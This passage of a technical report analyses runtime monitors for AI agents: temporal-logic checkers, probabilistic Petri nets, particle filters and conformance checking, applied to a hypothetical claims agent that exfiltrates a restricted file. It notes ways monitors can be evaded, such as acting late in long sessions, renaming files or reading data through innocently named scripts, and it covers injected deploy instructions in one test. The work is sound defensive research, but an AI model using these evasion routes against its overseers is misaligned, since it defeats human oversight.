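Most monitors translate the formula into an automaton, a fixed diagram of states and transitions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because an operator can read what remains of the formula at every step. The operator can see which rule the agent broke and at which action, and can add a rule without rebuilding the monitor.

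TRAC's verdicts are provably sound if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a wrong label and never omits a right one. In that case, if TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the session could satisfy the formula, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation could violate it. With an ordinary classifier, the verdict is still correct for the labels TRAC received, but it may be wrong for the session.

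In TRAC's tests, the labeller was an LLM. Its prompt contained the text of an action and a list of propositions, such as an item, a tool or a kind of action, and asked whether the action used that item or tool, or was of that kind. The prompt also included examples for some propositions. The labelled traces came from agents in three simulated environments, where the tasks were to deliver 20 packages by truck, cook a meal in a text game, and take a measurement with a thermometer. The agents had to follow rules such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and "if you take an item, examine it in the next step".

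The six labelling models, from Qwen-7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right 98–99% of the time in the thermometer task and 87–99% of the time in the cooking task. In the truck task, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Such similar scores from models of very different sizes suggest that their errors share a cause. One possible cause is that some truck rules depend on the state of the world, such as whether a loading area is free, which even a larger model couldn't determine from the text of a single action.

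These are accuracies over all labels, so they don't give the hit rate or the false-positive rate. If a proposition is true at only 2% of actions, a labeller that never assigns it is 98% accurate.

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with LLM judges that read the whole trace and the rules in plain English. Over 40 runs, TRAC with an LLM labeller had the highest F1 score (which combines precision with the share of real cases found) in each environment. Even with a small labelling model, it did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true labels at every step did not reliably help them, which suggests their difficulty was keeping track of order and timing.

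A second experiment on artificial traces supports that explanation. When the formula required only A and later B, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, while frontier models stayed accurate at gaps of up to 1,000. With a much more complex formula, frontier models also got worse as the gap grew.

These results show that a program tracks order better than the LLMs of the time did. But the correct answers in the comparison with judges came from TRAC itself, running on labels from hand-written rules, so the results don't show that TRAC finds the violations a person would find. If a formula misstated the intended rule, TRAC would still have scored well.

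### Checking a call before it runs

An extended version of TRAC predicts violations by sampling the agent's possible next steps, and intervenes if the risk is high. Two other systems check the tool call the agent actually requests, before it runs.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a first-order LTL over finite traces, with variables for data but no time limits. Before each call runs, the system adds it to the trace so far and blocks it if the extended trace definitely breaks a rule. The system can't enforce "eventually" rules this way, since the agent might still comply later, so it checks them at the end.

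Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of artificial task built from simple arithmetic tools. The models' main weakness was the order of calls. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. One setting blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. That setting raised compliance for five of the seven models, from 0.60 to 0.87 in the best case, and lowered it slightly for two strong ones. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule and gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for three of the models.

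*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which ties each rule to particular data. For instance, a shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by e-mail address and the order belongs to that customer. Without the last condition, a customer could identify himself correctly and then read someone else's order. Agent-C passes the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, to a solver for logical formulas. If the call would break a rule, the agent's model must generate another.

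In tests with simulated shop and airline customers, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

The 100% is not very surprising, because Agent-C refuses any call that breaks a rule. It also reads exact tool names, arguments and database records, so it doesn't need a classifier. AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks are equally free of classifier error. An exact check of the recipient's domain would be as reliable for "sends data outside", but "contains restricted data" usually requires a judgement.

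An exact check can still give the wrong verdict if the formula misstates the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the published rule checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not that the card exists. Writing formulas automatically is harder still. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 25–34% of LLM translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic about frontier models and their own, simpler language.

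### The effect of an error depends on its place in the formula

Under the rule □(C → ◆P), the monitor raises a flag when C ∧ ¬◆P holds, that is, when there is a send and no approval so far. There are four ways for a label to be wrong:

| Error | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless action gets the label "send" | It looks for an approval and finds none | False alarm |
| An unauthorised send doesn't get the label "send" | It never looks for an approval | Miss |
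| A real approval doesn't get the label "approval" | It treats an authorised send as unauthorised | False alarm |
| An unrelated action gets the label "approval" | It treats a later unauthorised send as authorised | Miss |

The difference comes from the negation. C is not negated in the flag condition, so extra C labels can only add flags, whereas P is negated, so extra P labels can only remove them. In a longer formula, extra labels can likewise only remove flags if the label is under an odd number of negations. A classifier's false positives can therefore cause false alarms for some labels and misses for others.

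The temporal operator determines how many labels can make the verdict wrong. Detecting a send depends on the label of one action, but ◆P covers every earlier action, and a single false approval among them makes it true. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 and independent errors, a false approval has disabled the rule in 87% of sessions by action 200. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of sends, the monitor catches about 78% of unauthorised sends at action 20 but only 13% at action 200. An agent, or an attacker directing one, can therefore avoid detection more often by acting late, even without knowing anything about the monitor.

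False approvals also suppress false alarms. In harmless 200-action sessions with no real sends or approvals, they lower the false-alarm rate from 87% to 49%, because a false approval often comes before the first false send. Testing the rule only on harmless sessions can therefore make the monitor look better than it is.

Limiting how far back the monitor looks removes most of the problem. If an approval counts only within the 10 actions before the send, false approvals suppress the rule about 10% of the time, however long the session has lasted. But the limit causes a false alarm when a manager approves a transfer 30 actions in advance. It also exposes the false sends that false approvals used to hide, and false alarms rise from 49% to about 84% of harmless sessions. A rule that depends on a single noisy label isn't usable on its own at this error rate.

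Binding the approval to an object reduces the risk further, because a false approval then matters only if it concerns the exported file. If the session involves 20 files and each action concerns one of them at random, the effective false-positive rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0005. At action 200, the chance that a false approval silences the rule is about 10% without a time limit and 0.5% with the 10-action window.

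For the full theft, the variables can also link A, B and C. The table assumes a hit rate of 0.95, a theft in the last three actions of a 200-action session, and harmless sessions with no real A, B, C or P.

| Rule | Thefts recognised | Harmless sessions with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C in order | 86% | 32% |
| The same, with no earlier approval | 12% | 10% |
| The same, with no approval in the last 10 actions | 79% | about 30% |
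| A, B, C on one file, with no earlier approval for that file | 78% | 0.3% |

Adding the approval condition in its simplest form makes the monitor almost useless, because it then flags a late theft hardly more often than a harmless session. Requiring all the steps to involve the same file cuts false alarms about a hundredfold, because three false labels rarely concern the same file.

Real logs will be less favourable than this, because errors don't fall on files at random and the actions near a theft are likely to concern the stolen file. If that file is export.zip, for instance, a tool's acknowledgement of its upload would trigger the faulty "ack" rule in Kekatos and colleagues' classifier for that file. Binding also creates new errors. If the manager approves "record 4471" and the agent sends "export.zip", the monitor needs a way to connect the two. If it gets the label and the file each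 right 95% of the time, it recognises only 90% of real approvals, and false alarms on authorised sends rise from 5% to 10%. A thief who renames the file also breaks the link between B and C unless the monitor tracks renaming.

Labels that can silence a rule therefore warrant more evidence than labels that can trigger it. Reducing the false-positive rate for approvals to 0.001 would cut the share of silenced rules at action 200 from 87% to 18%, even without a time limit or binding. It would be best if the company's approval system wrote an approval identifier into the log, because the monitor could then look it up without a classifier.

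The operator "next" depends on the position of entries in the log, so a missing or extra entry can make the verdict wrong even if all the labels are right. For example, TRAC has a rule that the agent must examine an item in the step after taking it. If the log contained a stray entry between those two actions, the monitor would report a violation.

TRAC has a variant for noisy labels that restarts the formula after each final verdict. In the theft formula, a false approval then erases the progress so far, but it can make the monitor miss a theft only if it comes between the read and the e-mail. However, the restart also erases real approvals, so if the manager approves the transfer before the agent reads the record, the monitor raises a false alarm when the e-mail goes out.

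Mascle and colleagues instead use robust LTL. In ordinary LTL, one bad action breaks an "always" rule, whether the other 199 were good or bad. Robust LTL has five truth values, which distinguish an occasional lapse from a rule that never held. This is useful when a single violation might be noise, such as a drone's instability for a few minutes at take-off. It doesn't help much with theft, where one e-mail is enough to do the damage.

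### Verdicts that admit uncertainty

The logics so far treat a missing label as proof that the event didn't happen. This is a poor assumption when the log leaves out e-mail recipients or the manager approves transfers by telephone. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither holds, the proposition's truth is unknown. In one of their examples, a robot inspecting barrels of nuclear waste can't always distinguish a cut from a rust stain. The equivalent for the claims agent is an e-mail with no recorded recipient, which may have gone inside or outside the company.

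The monitor then has six possible verdicts. For the rule "no external send before an approval", they are:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | A clear approval came before any send |
| Violated | There was a clear send, and no earlier action could have been an approval |
| Undefined for good | There was a clear send, and an earlier action may have been an approval |
| Unknown, but never satisfied | An e-mail may have gone outside, with no approval before it |
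| Unknown, but never violated | An action may have been an approval, and there has been no send yet |
| Unknown | Only unrelated actions so far |

Ferrando and Malvone prove that if the monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would return the same verdict. An operator can therefore act on a "violated" verdict and send the undefined cases to a person. The guarantee holds only if everything the monitor treats as known is correct. If the classifier confidently labels an unrelated action "approval", the monitor will wrongly return "satisfied".

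This approach needs a larger monitor, with three automata where the standard construction has two, and it gives many more inconclusive answers. Suppose the classifier labels 3% of actions "don't know" for approval. By action 200, 99.8% of sessions contain at least one action that may have been an approval, so the monitor can hardly ever report an unauthorised send as a definite violation. With a 10-action window, the figure is 26%. Unknown labels accumulate over a session just as false ones do, and an operator who wants useful verdicts needs the same remedies. If managers can give approvals that never reach the log, the monitor can never report a definite violation, because any send might have been approved.

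Subjective LTL, which Herd and colleagues propose, replaces true and false with an opinion made up of three numbers: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. They can come from counts of evidence. With r observations in favour and s against,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no evidence, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 observations on each side, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If the prior probability is a half, both opinions correspond to a probability of 0.5. More logging might resolve the first case, but a person may have to decide the second because there is already plenty of evidence and it conflicts.

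The operators "eventually" and "always" combine the opinions from successive steps. The verdict is "inconclusive" until the combined belief or disbelief passes a threshold, when it becomes "satisfied" or "refuted". "Satisfied" here means that the accumulated belief was high enough, which is a weaker claim than in ordinary LTL, where it means that no continuation could change the result.

The verdict also depends on how the monitor combines the evidence. Herd and colleagues tried three methods on artificial traces of 80 steps, with a belief threshold of 0.8. In one trace, an agent's confidence that it was safe was high except for a brief drop. Two of the methods returned "satisfied" for the rule "always safe", and the third returned "refuted". Herd and colleagues say the choice of method belongs to whoever writes the rule, and recommend no default. That is a difficult choice to leave open,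 because two operators could apply the same formula to the same trace and reach opposite verdicts.

Combining evidence in this way suits a lasting condition, such as "this account is in an attacker's hands", where each action adds a little information, but not a single event. Suppose 199 actions are clearly not external sends, with a disbelief of 0.8 each, and the 200th clearly is, with a belief of 0.8. If the monitor adds up the evidence, the belief that a send has occurred is about 0.005, because the 199 ordinary actions outweigh the one send. The published version also has no "until" operator, so it can't directly express "no send until an approval", and Herd and colleagues have not yet tested it on a real system.

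## How do probabilistic Petri nets tolerate missing and spurious detections?

The theft formula needs a label for every step. If the classifier misses the packing of the file, the formula never becomes true, however clearly the classifier detects the read and the e-mail. A Petri net can describe the same behaviour, and a probabilistic Petri net can continue a match past a missing step at a lower score.

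A Petri net is a diagram with two kinds of node. Places represent conditions, such as "the agent has read a restricted record", and transitions represent events that change those conditions. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. A place can hold tokens, which are counters unrelated to the text tokens that a language model processes. The number of tokens in each place defines the net's current state, called its marking.

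A transition t is enabled when each of its input places holds enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. If Pre(x, t) is the number of tokens that t takes from place x, and Post(x, t) the number it puts there, then t needs M(x) ≥ Pre(x, t) in every place, and firing it changes the marking M to

M′(x) = M(x) − Pre(x, t) + Post(x, t).

Four places in a row are enough to model the claims agent's theft: "start", "record read", "file packed" and "file sent". A single token begins in "start" and moves to the next place with each of the actions A, B and C.

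Nets are more useful when steps run in parallel. Suppose the claims agent uses two sub-agents, and one reads and packs the record while the other opens an account with an outside file-sharing service. The upload can start only when both have finished. In a net, the opening transition puts a token in each of two branches, and the upload transition needs a token at the end of both, so the branches can finish in either order. An automaton is in one state at a time, so it needs a separate state for each combination of progress. For five sub-agents with three steps each, the automaton needs 4⁵, or 1,024, states, while the net's branches have 20 places. *Probabilistic Complex Event Recognition* (Alevizos, Skarlatidis and colleagues, 2017), a survey of methods for finding patterns in uncertain event streams, lists concurrency and synchronisation as strengths of Petri nets, though researchers use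 them less often than automata or logic.

### Scores and skips

The best-known probabilistic version comes from video surveillance. Albanese, Chellappa and colleagues (2008), in *A Constrained Probabilistic Petri Net Framework for Human Activity Detection in Video*, wanted to find activities in footage from banks and airports, where image-analysis software labels the frames and often gets them wrong. Their net is a tuple (S, T, →, F, δ). (S replaces the usual P for places, because P stands for an approval here.)

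- S is the set of places, including a start and an end, and T is the set of transitions.
- → is the set of arrows.
- F gives each place a probability distribution over the transitions that leave it.
- δ gives each transition a set of labels, all of which must be present before it can fire.

Each token starts with a score of 1. When a transition fires, it multiplies the score by the transition's probability, and if it joins several branches, it also multiplies together the scores of the tokens it removes. Albanese and colleagues treat the score of a token that reaches the end as the probability that the activity occurred. A modeller can also forbid certain actions during the activity and set time limits, such as requiring the e-mail within an hour of the packing.

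Probabilistic Petri nets handle missing detections with "skip" transitions, which have a low probability and no label condition, so a token can pass a step that was not detected. Otherwise, a token waits for its next label, so a spurious detection of any other label has no effect unless that label is forbidden. If the spurious label is the one the token is waiting for, the token moves forward, which is how false alarms arise.

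Albanese and colleagues suggest setting the skip probabilities from the error rates of the low-level detectors. For the claims agent, the confusion matrix from the start of this report supplies them:

| Step | Label needed | Probability with the label | Probability of a skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → record read | A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| record read → file packed | B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| file packed → file sent | C | 0.90 | 0.10 |

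The skip probability of 0.20 for packing covers the 15% of cases where the classifier gives no label and the 5% where it gives the label C. The skip probability can also account for actions missing from the log. If 3% of packing actions go unrecorded, it rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.80, or about 0.22.

A theft with all three labels scores 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648. If only the packing label is missing, the score is 0.162, and if only one of the other two is missing, it is 0.072. With two labels missing, the score is at most 0.018. The threshold for a flag therefore determines which labels can be missing from a theft that the monitor still flags.

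### Searching a session for the shortest match

Albanese and colleagues designed algorithms for identifying which of several activities most probably occurred in a video, and for finding the minimal segments that contain a given activity with a score above a threshold. Their PPN-MPS algorithm does the second task. A segment is minimal if no shorter segment inside it also scores above the threshold.

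When applied to a log, the algorithm reads one action at a time and keeps a list of partial matches, each with a marking, a score and the action at which it began. A new partial match can begin at any action. When an action has the label that a partial match needs next, the match's token moves on and its score changes. Because a skip needs no label, the algorithm keeps two versions of the partial match, one with the skip and one without.

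The list would grow quickly without pruning. For each partial match, the monitor multiplies the score so far by the highest score the remaining steps could still give. If the product is below the threshold, the match cannot succeed and the monitor drops it. The table shows the search on the invented session, following only the match that begins with the read, with a threshold of 0.1 and a classifier that misses the packing.

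| Action | Label | Partial matches kept (score) | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | start (1) | read skipped, at best 0.072 |
| read_record | A | record read (0.90); file packed, by a skip (0.18) | file sent, by two skips (0.018) |
| write_file | none | the same two | |
| send_email | C | file sent (0.162); record read (0.90) | |

The completed match scores 0.162, and the monitor flags the segment from 10:02 to 10:07. The strict formula would have missed this theft.

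Later actions affect two partial matches with the same marking and score in the same way, so the monitor only needs to keep the one that began later. If it kept every partial match, its list could grow with the session and its total work with the square of the session's length. The claims agent's net has four markings and few possible scores, so the list stays short and the work is proportional to the number of actions. Alevizos and colleagues report that the 2008 system took about three seconds to process videos with 60 types of event, but they describe the throughput of Petri-net methods in general as low or unknown.

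Searching for segments also makes the effect of an approval depend on its timing. If P is a forbidden action, an approval between the read and the e-mail ends the match, but an approval before the read is outside the segment and has no effect. False approvals early in a session therefore can't suppress the alarm, so this avoids the main weakness of the simple temporal rule. However, the monitor raises a false alarm if a manager approves the transfer before the agent opens the record, as in TRAC's restarting variant. To avoid this, the net needs a separate place that records approvals, but a false approval can then suppress the alarm again.

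### Tests on video and the limits of skips

Albanese and colleagues tested their algorithms on surveillance videos of banks and an airport tarmac and reported that they were fast and gave high-quality results. Udrea, Albanese and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier model in *Detecting Stochastically Scheduled Activities in Video*, after comparing its output on staged bank robberies with human reviewers' judgements. Staged robberies can show that a method finds the activity, but they are weak evidence about how often it would raise false alarms over weeks of ordinary footage.

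A skip works best when one label is missing from an otherwise intact chain, for example because someone walked behind a pillar. If the software mistakes a person for a piece of luggage, it will probably mislabel everything that person does, and the match will need a skip at every step. A tracking error can also split one person into two, so that the first half of the activity is assigned to one person and the second half to another, and skips can't reconnect the two halves.

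In agent logs, too, one mistake can cause several missed detections. If the classifier doesn't recognise record 4471 as restricted, it may miss the read, the packing and the e-mail. The net would score these three skips at 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.002. But if the classifier misjudges 10% of records, and a misjudged record causes all three misses, the real probability of this pattern in a theft is about 0.1, fifty times higher. Renaming a file is the equivalent of a tracking error. The remedy in both cases is to correct the underlying fact, such as which records are restricted or which file came from which, because allowing more skips would make every pattern easier to match.

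### The same net on agent logs

The net receives labels without their probabilities. If an LLM judge is 51% sure that one e-mail contains restricted data and 99% sure that another does, and a threshold turns both judgments into the label C, the net gives them the same score. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this early rounding discards small uncertainties that can add up over many steps.

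The score isn't a calibrated probability either. Every session in which the classifier finds all three steps scores 0.648. Suppose sessions have 200 actions, one in 1,000 sessions contains a theft, and classifier errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 0.001 per label, 36% of the sessions with a complete match contain a theft, but with a rate of 0.01, only 0.2% do. The score is the same in both cases because the net includes the probability of seeing these labels in a theft but not in a harmless session.

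Scores also depend on how the modeller draws the net. A behaviour with ten steps gets a lower score than one with three, even if every label is present. In a net with parallel branches, copying the score so far to each branch would count it twice when the branches join. An operator therefore can't compare scores from different nets or set one threshold for all of them.

Actions that match nothing present another difficulty. The claims agent's session of 200 actions has 197 of them. If each one cost a factor of 0.05, a typical skip probability, the score would fall to 0.0025 after two, and the monitor would discard nearly every long session. Even a mild factor of 0.95 leaves only 0.00004 after 197 actions. Irrelevant actions must be free, as they are when the token simply waits. This is also the right treatment in principle, because an unrelated action is about as likely in a session with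 a theft as in one without, and so it is no evidence either way. (Trace alignment, a related method that looks for the cheapest way to make a whole trace fit a net, has to set a price for such actions too.)

The net recognises more thefts when it doesn't penalise irrelevant actions and bases skips on the confusion matrix, but this has a drawback. The table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.001 per label, 200 actions per session, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and independent errors. It leaves out approvals.

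| Steps the monitor may skip | Threshold between | Thefts recognised | Harmless sessions with a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 and 0.648 | 65% | 0.11% | 36% |
| Packing only | 0.072 and 0.162 | 81% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Any one step | 0.018 and 0.072 | 95% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

With each allowed skip, a false alarm requires one fewer detection. If the monitor can skip the packing step, two false labels in the right order are enough, and the false-alarm rate rises about fifteenfold. At the lowest threshold, the monitor also flags an agent that reads and packs a record but never sends it, because it treats sending as the skipped step. Claims agents may do this every day when they archive files, so the real precision would be lower still. It seems wise to let the monitor skip only steps that don't decide whether the session is harmful, which would rule out skipping the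 e-mail.

Binding all the steps to one file makes skips affordable. In a coloured Petri net, tokens carry data, so a token can hold the name of the file it refers to, and a transition can require that name to match. Suppose again that the session involves 20 files and each action concerns one of them at random. False labels then have to fall on the same file:

| Steps the monitor may skip | Harmless sessions with a false alarm | Precision |
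|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% | 99% |
| Packing only | 0.10% | 45% |
| Any one step | 0.30% | 24% |

With a skip for packing, the monitor recognises 81% of thefts, and nearly half of its flags are correct. These figures depend on the monitor identifying the file correctly at every step, and clustered errors would make them worse. The published probabilistic nets offer little help with identifying the file. Alevizos and colleagues call them "not truly relational" because they have limited means of expressing that two events share the same object.

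Skip probabilities estimated from ordinary actions don't apply to a disguised attack. A skip probability of 0.10 for reading the record may be accurate for careless employees but far too low for someone who reads it through an innocently named script.

### Particles instead of a single score

Another kind of probabilistic net keeps the uncertainty of each observation. *Propagating Uncertainty in Petri Nets for Activity Recognition* (Lavee, Rudzsky and Rivlin, 2010) combines a Petri net with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many guesses, called particles. Each particle is one possible marking of the net, and the share of particles with a given marking approximates that marking's probability.

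*Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes how a particle filter monitors a program. For each observation, the filter moves each particle to a possible next state, weights it by how well that state explains the observation, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

In an example with 1,000 particles for the claims agent, 900 are at "start" and 100 at "record read". An agent that has read a restricted record packs it with its next action 10% of the time, so ten particles move to "file packed". If the next label is B, these ten each get a weight of 0.80, the hit rate for packing, and the other 990 each get 0.01, the probability of a false B on an unrelated action. The ten have a total weight of 8 and the rest 9.9, so about 447 of the 1,000 particles are at "file packed" after the new draw.

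If the classifier gives the action no label, the ten particles each get a weight of 0.15 and the rest get 0.96. One or two of the ten will probably survive, and they can still move to "file sent" when the e-mail goes out. The filter doesn't need a skip transition because the weights already include the chance of a missed label. It also accounts for the possibility that the label was false, so its output is closer to a real probability than the score in Albanese and colleagues' net. The particles approximate an exact calculation called Bayesian filtering.

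In a talk on his doctoral thesis, Lavee (2012) said he chose Petri nets over hidden Markov models, a standard way to model sequences with unobserved states, because of a shortage of training examples. Hidden Markov models generally need about as many examples as they have states, and interesting activities in surveillance video are rare. An expert can write a Petri net without any examples. The same reasoning applies to agents, since few companies have a collection of recorded thefts to train on.

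Lavee, Rudzsky and Rivlin (2013), in *Propagating Certainty in Petri Nets for Activity Recognition*, compared the particle-filter net with several other methods on surveillance video and concluded that it was more robust. All the methods used the same low-level detections, which made the comparison fairer than if each had used its own. According to Alevizos and colleagues, the particle-filter net found more true activities than the deterministic version but raised slightly more false positives. That increase may be acceptable when an operator watches a few cameras, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the extra false positives could outweigh the extra true detections.

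The particles can also fail to represent rare behaviours. If the true probability of a theft is 1 in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 particles has a 37% chance of containing none that represents it. The filter may then miss the theft until a particle happens to take that path. Using far more particles or a smaller net helps. Lavee later separated the physical constraints of a scene from the activity, which reduced the number of states and gave better results with less computation. For an agent, one net might describe what its tools and permissions allow, and a much smaller one might describe the theft.

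The method still assumes that errors in different observations are independent. If a judge misreads the whole task, its errors will push the particles in the same wrong direction at every step, and the filter will assign very high probability to a wrong state.

### An exact net that controls an agent

Recent work on AI agents also uses Petri nets, but without probabilities. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) place a net between an agent and its tools, where it allows or refuses each call before the call runs. Tokens represent approvals, budgets and capabilities. This "agentic execution Petri net" is a coloured net in which each transition is also labelled with an action, the party responsible for it, and whether the system can refuse it.

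A call runs only if it passes four checks. An interface must recognise the call as one of the net's transitions, and a validator must accept its arguments. The transition must also be enabled, and a supervisor must permit it. The supervisor is a precomputed table that rules out any step after which events beyond the system's control could lead to a forbidden marking.

In this net, an agent can use up an approval. The manager's decision puts one token in a place called "approved", and sending the file removes it, so that

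tokens in "approved" = initial tokens + approvals − sends ≥ 0.

The number of sends can therefore never exceed the number of approvals. The temporal rule □(C → ◆P) is weaker, because one approval permits any number of later sends. No LTL formula can express the one-for-one rule for an unlimited number of approvals, since no finite automaton can count without limit. If the token also carries a fingerprint of the approved file, the agent can't use the approval to send a different file.

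Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software, modeled by a net with 20 places, 18 transitions and only 32 reachable markings. Computing the supervisor revealed a flaw in a simpler design, in which a release went live with no further step once the agent had started it. Because an incident could freeze all releases after one had started but before it went live, no safe supervisor could ever allow a release to start. Adding a separate "publish" step, which the system can block, solved the problem.

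The test used a script that proposed the right actions in order, except that it sometimes tried to act two steps early or followed an injected instruction to deploy immediately. It covered 10,000 simulated episodes at each of several injection rates, up to 50%. The net allowed no unauthorised deployments and every task was completed, but the net also refused about 1.5 legitimate, premature actions per episode. A simulated classifier that looked only for injected instructions allowed unauthorised deployments in about 15% of episodes even without injections, because the script sometimes deployed too early by itself.

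The zero follows from the net's rules, since the deployment transition needs an approval token and there wasn't one. The test used a script instead of an LLM, and the script's actions always mapped to the right transitions. Gu and Zhu's safety proof depends on four assumptions, including this correct mapping, and they describe the interface that does the mapping as the part most prone to error in practice. If the interface mistakes a command that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy, the guarantee fails.

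For the claims agent, the interface would have to decide whether an e-mail sends restricted data outside, which is the same decision the classifier makes. With a hit rate of 0.90, it would treat one unapproved send in ten as an ordinary e-mail, and the net would allow it. With a false-positive rate of 0.02, it would also require approval for about four harmless actions in a 200-action session. Gu and Zhu explicitly exclude data leaks through permitted calls from their guarantee, and they leave partially observable markings to future work.

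Wrong refusals also lead to extra model calls when the agent tries again. Gu and Zhu show that a supervisor that refuses as little as possible at each step can cause more refusals overall than a stricter one. In the release example, suppose the agent proposes deployment 90% of the time when the tests have run but the security scan hasn't. This causes 4.4 extra refusals on average, or 1.2 if the supervisor makes the scan run first. The calculation assumes that a refused agent chooses its next proposal with the same probabilities as before, which a real LLM may not do.

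No published study appears to have tested a probabilistic Petri net on the logs of AI agents, and the most closely related work uses other models. Among the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only *ProbGuard* (2025) treats safety probabilistically. It learns a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and at each step calculates the probability that the agent will comply with a rule. It predicts what the agent may do next but doesn't correct for misread actions, because it assumes the current state is known. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) addresses missing events directly, in a notation that can also describe interleaved interactions between several agents, but it hasn't yet been tested in real-world settings.

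## Can the monitor use the classifier's probabilities instead of a single label?

Many classifiers calculate a probability for every possible label, but most of the monitors described so far keep only the most probable label. Suppose the classifier is certain that the claims agent read a restricted record (A) and sent data outside (C), but gives the write_file call between them probabilities of 0.4 for "packs a restricted record" (B) and 0.6 for "other". If the monitor keeps only the most probable label, the trace becomes A, other, C, which does not match the theft pattern.

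The discarded score of 0.4 was strong evidence of a packing. Only 20 of the 1,000 actions in the hand-checked sample were packings, so if the score is calibrated, what the classifier observed was about 33 times as probable for a packing as for an action that wasn't one. About 40 of every 100 actions with this score would be packings, and the monitor would miss all of them. It can't recover this information from the confusion matrix, which contains only averages. Three of the 873 unlabelled actions in the sample were packings, so a monitor that receives only "no label" would put the probability at 0.3%.

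Keeping only the top label can also cause false alarms. *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events* (Zheng, Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot, 2022) describes a system that uses sensors to monitor an older person's daily routine. The system might give a movement a 34% probability of "answering the phone" and 33% of "drinking from a cup". Keeping only the first label could trigger an unnecessary dehydration alert.

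### Matching a trace to a process model

Conformance checking compares a trace with a process model, which is a description of how the work should run and usually takes the form of a Petri net. According to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), the state-of-the-art technique is alignment, which pairs the trace with one complete path through the model. An alignment consists of three kinds of move:

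- In a matching move, the trace and the path both advance by a step with the same label.
- In a log-only move, the trace contains an action that the path doesn't have.
- In a model-only move, the path requires an action that the trace doesn't have.

Matching moves normally cost 0 and the others cost 1. The optimal alignment is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a small model of the claims agent's permitted work has two paths. In one, the agent reads a record, writes an unrelated file and sends an external e-mail (A, other, C). In the other, it reads the record, packs it, gets an approval and sends it by external e-mail (A, B, P, C). The trace A, B, C matches the second path except for the missing P, so aligning them takes one model-only move, with a penalty of 1. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict on a formula, the alignment also identifies the missing step.

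To find the optimal alignment, a program combines the trace and the model into one net, called the synchronous product, with a transition for every possible move. Each route from the start to the end of this net is an alignment, so the program can use a standard shortest-path search.

### Costs for uncertain labels

Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal (2022), in *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs*, extended this method to logs in which each event is a probability distribution over labels. Their "stochastic trace model" is a chain of places with one step per event. Each step has several parallel transitions, one for each possible label, and their probabilities add up to 1. In the synchronous product, a matching move takes its probability p from the trace and costs

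f(p) = 1 − e^(1 − 1/p).

A label with probability p = 1 has a cost of 0, as in the standard method. The cost is 0.05 at p = 0.95, 0.49 at 0.6 and 0.78 at 0.4, and it approaches 1 as p approaches 0. Log-only and model-only moves still have a cost of 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the method on two public logs, one with about 13,000 loan and overdraft applications and the other with more than 250,000 purchase-order traces. For each log, they built a model from 15 traces and made another 85 uncertain by adding one to three random alternative labels to some or all of their events. They gave the true label a probability of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The average cost rose as they made more events uncertain, and fell towards the standard cost as the true label's probability approached 1. Both changes make sense, but the experiments didn't measure how often the method detects a real deviation.

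The total cost is also hard to interpret in a long session. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95 at each of 200 actions, a session that follows the model perfectly has a total cost of about 10, the same as ten unmatched moves in a log whose labels are known for certain. Bogdanov and colleagues found higher costs for longer traces too.

Zheng and colleagues criticise the method for accepting any label the model expects, however improbable it is. This follows from the costs. Replacing an expected label with a different one takes a log-only move and a model-only move, which together cost 2, while a matching move never costs more than 1. Their own method, ProbCost, uses logarithms and a parameter ε between 0 and 1:

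| Move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Matching | −log p |
| Log-only | −log p − log ε |
| Model-only | −log ε |

Suppose the model expects a label with probability x and the only alternative has probability 1 − x. A match costs −log x, and a mismatch costs −log(1 − x) − 2 log ε, so the match is cheaper if

x/(1 − x) > ε².

A small ε penalizes mismatches heavily and gives the model more weight. As ε approaches 1, the method gets closer to the usual practice of taking the most probable label.

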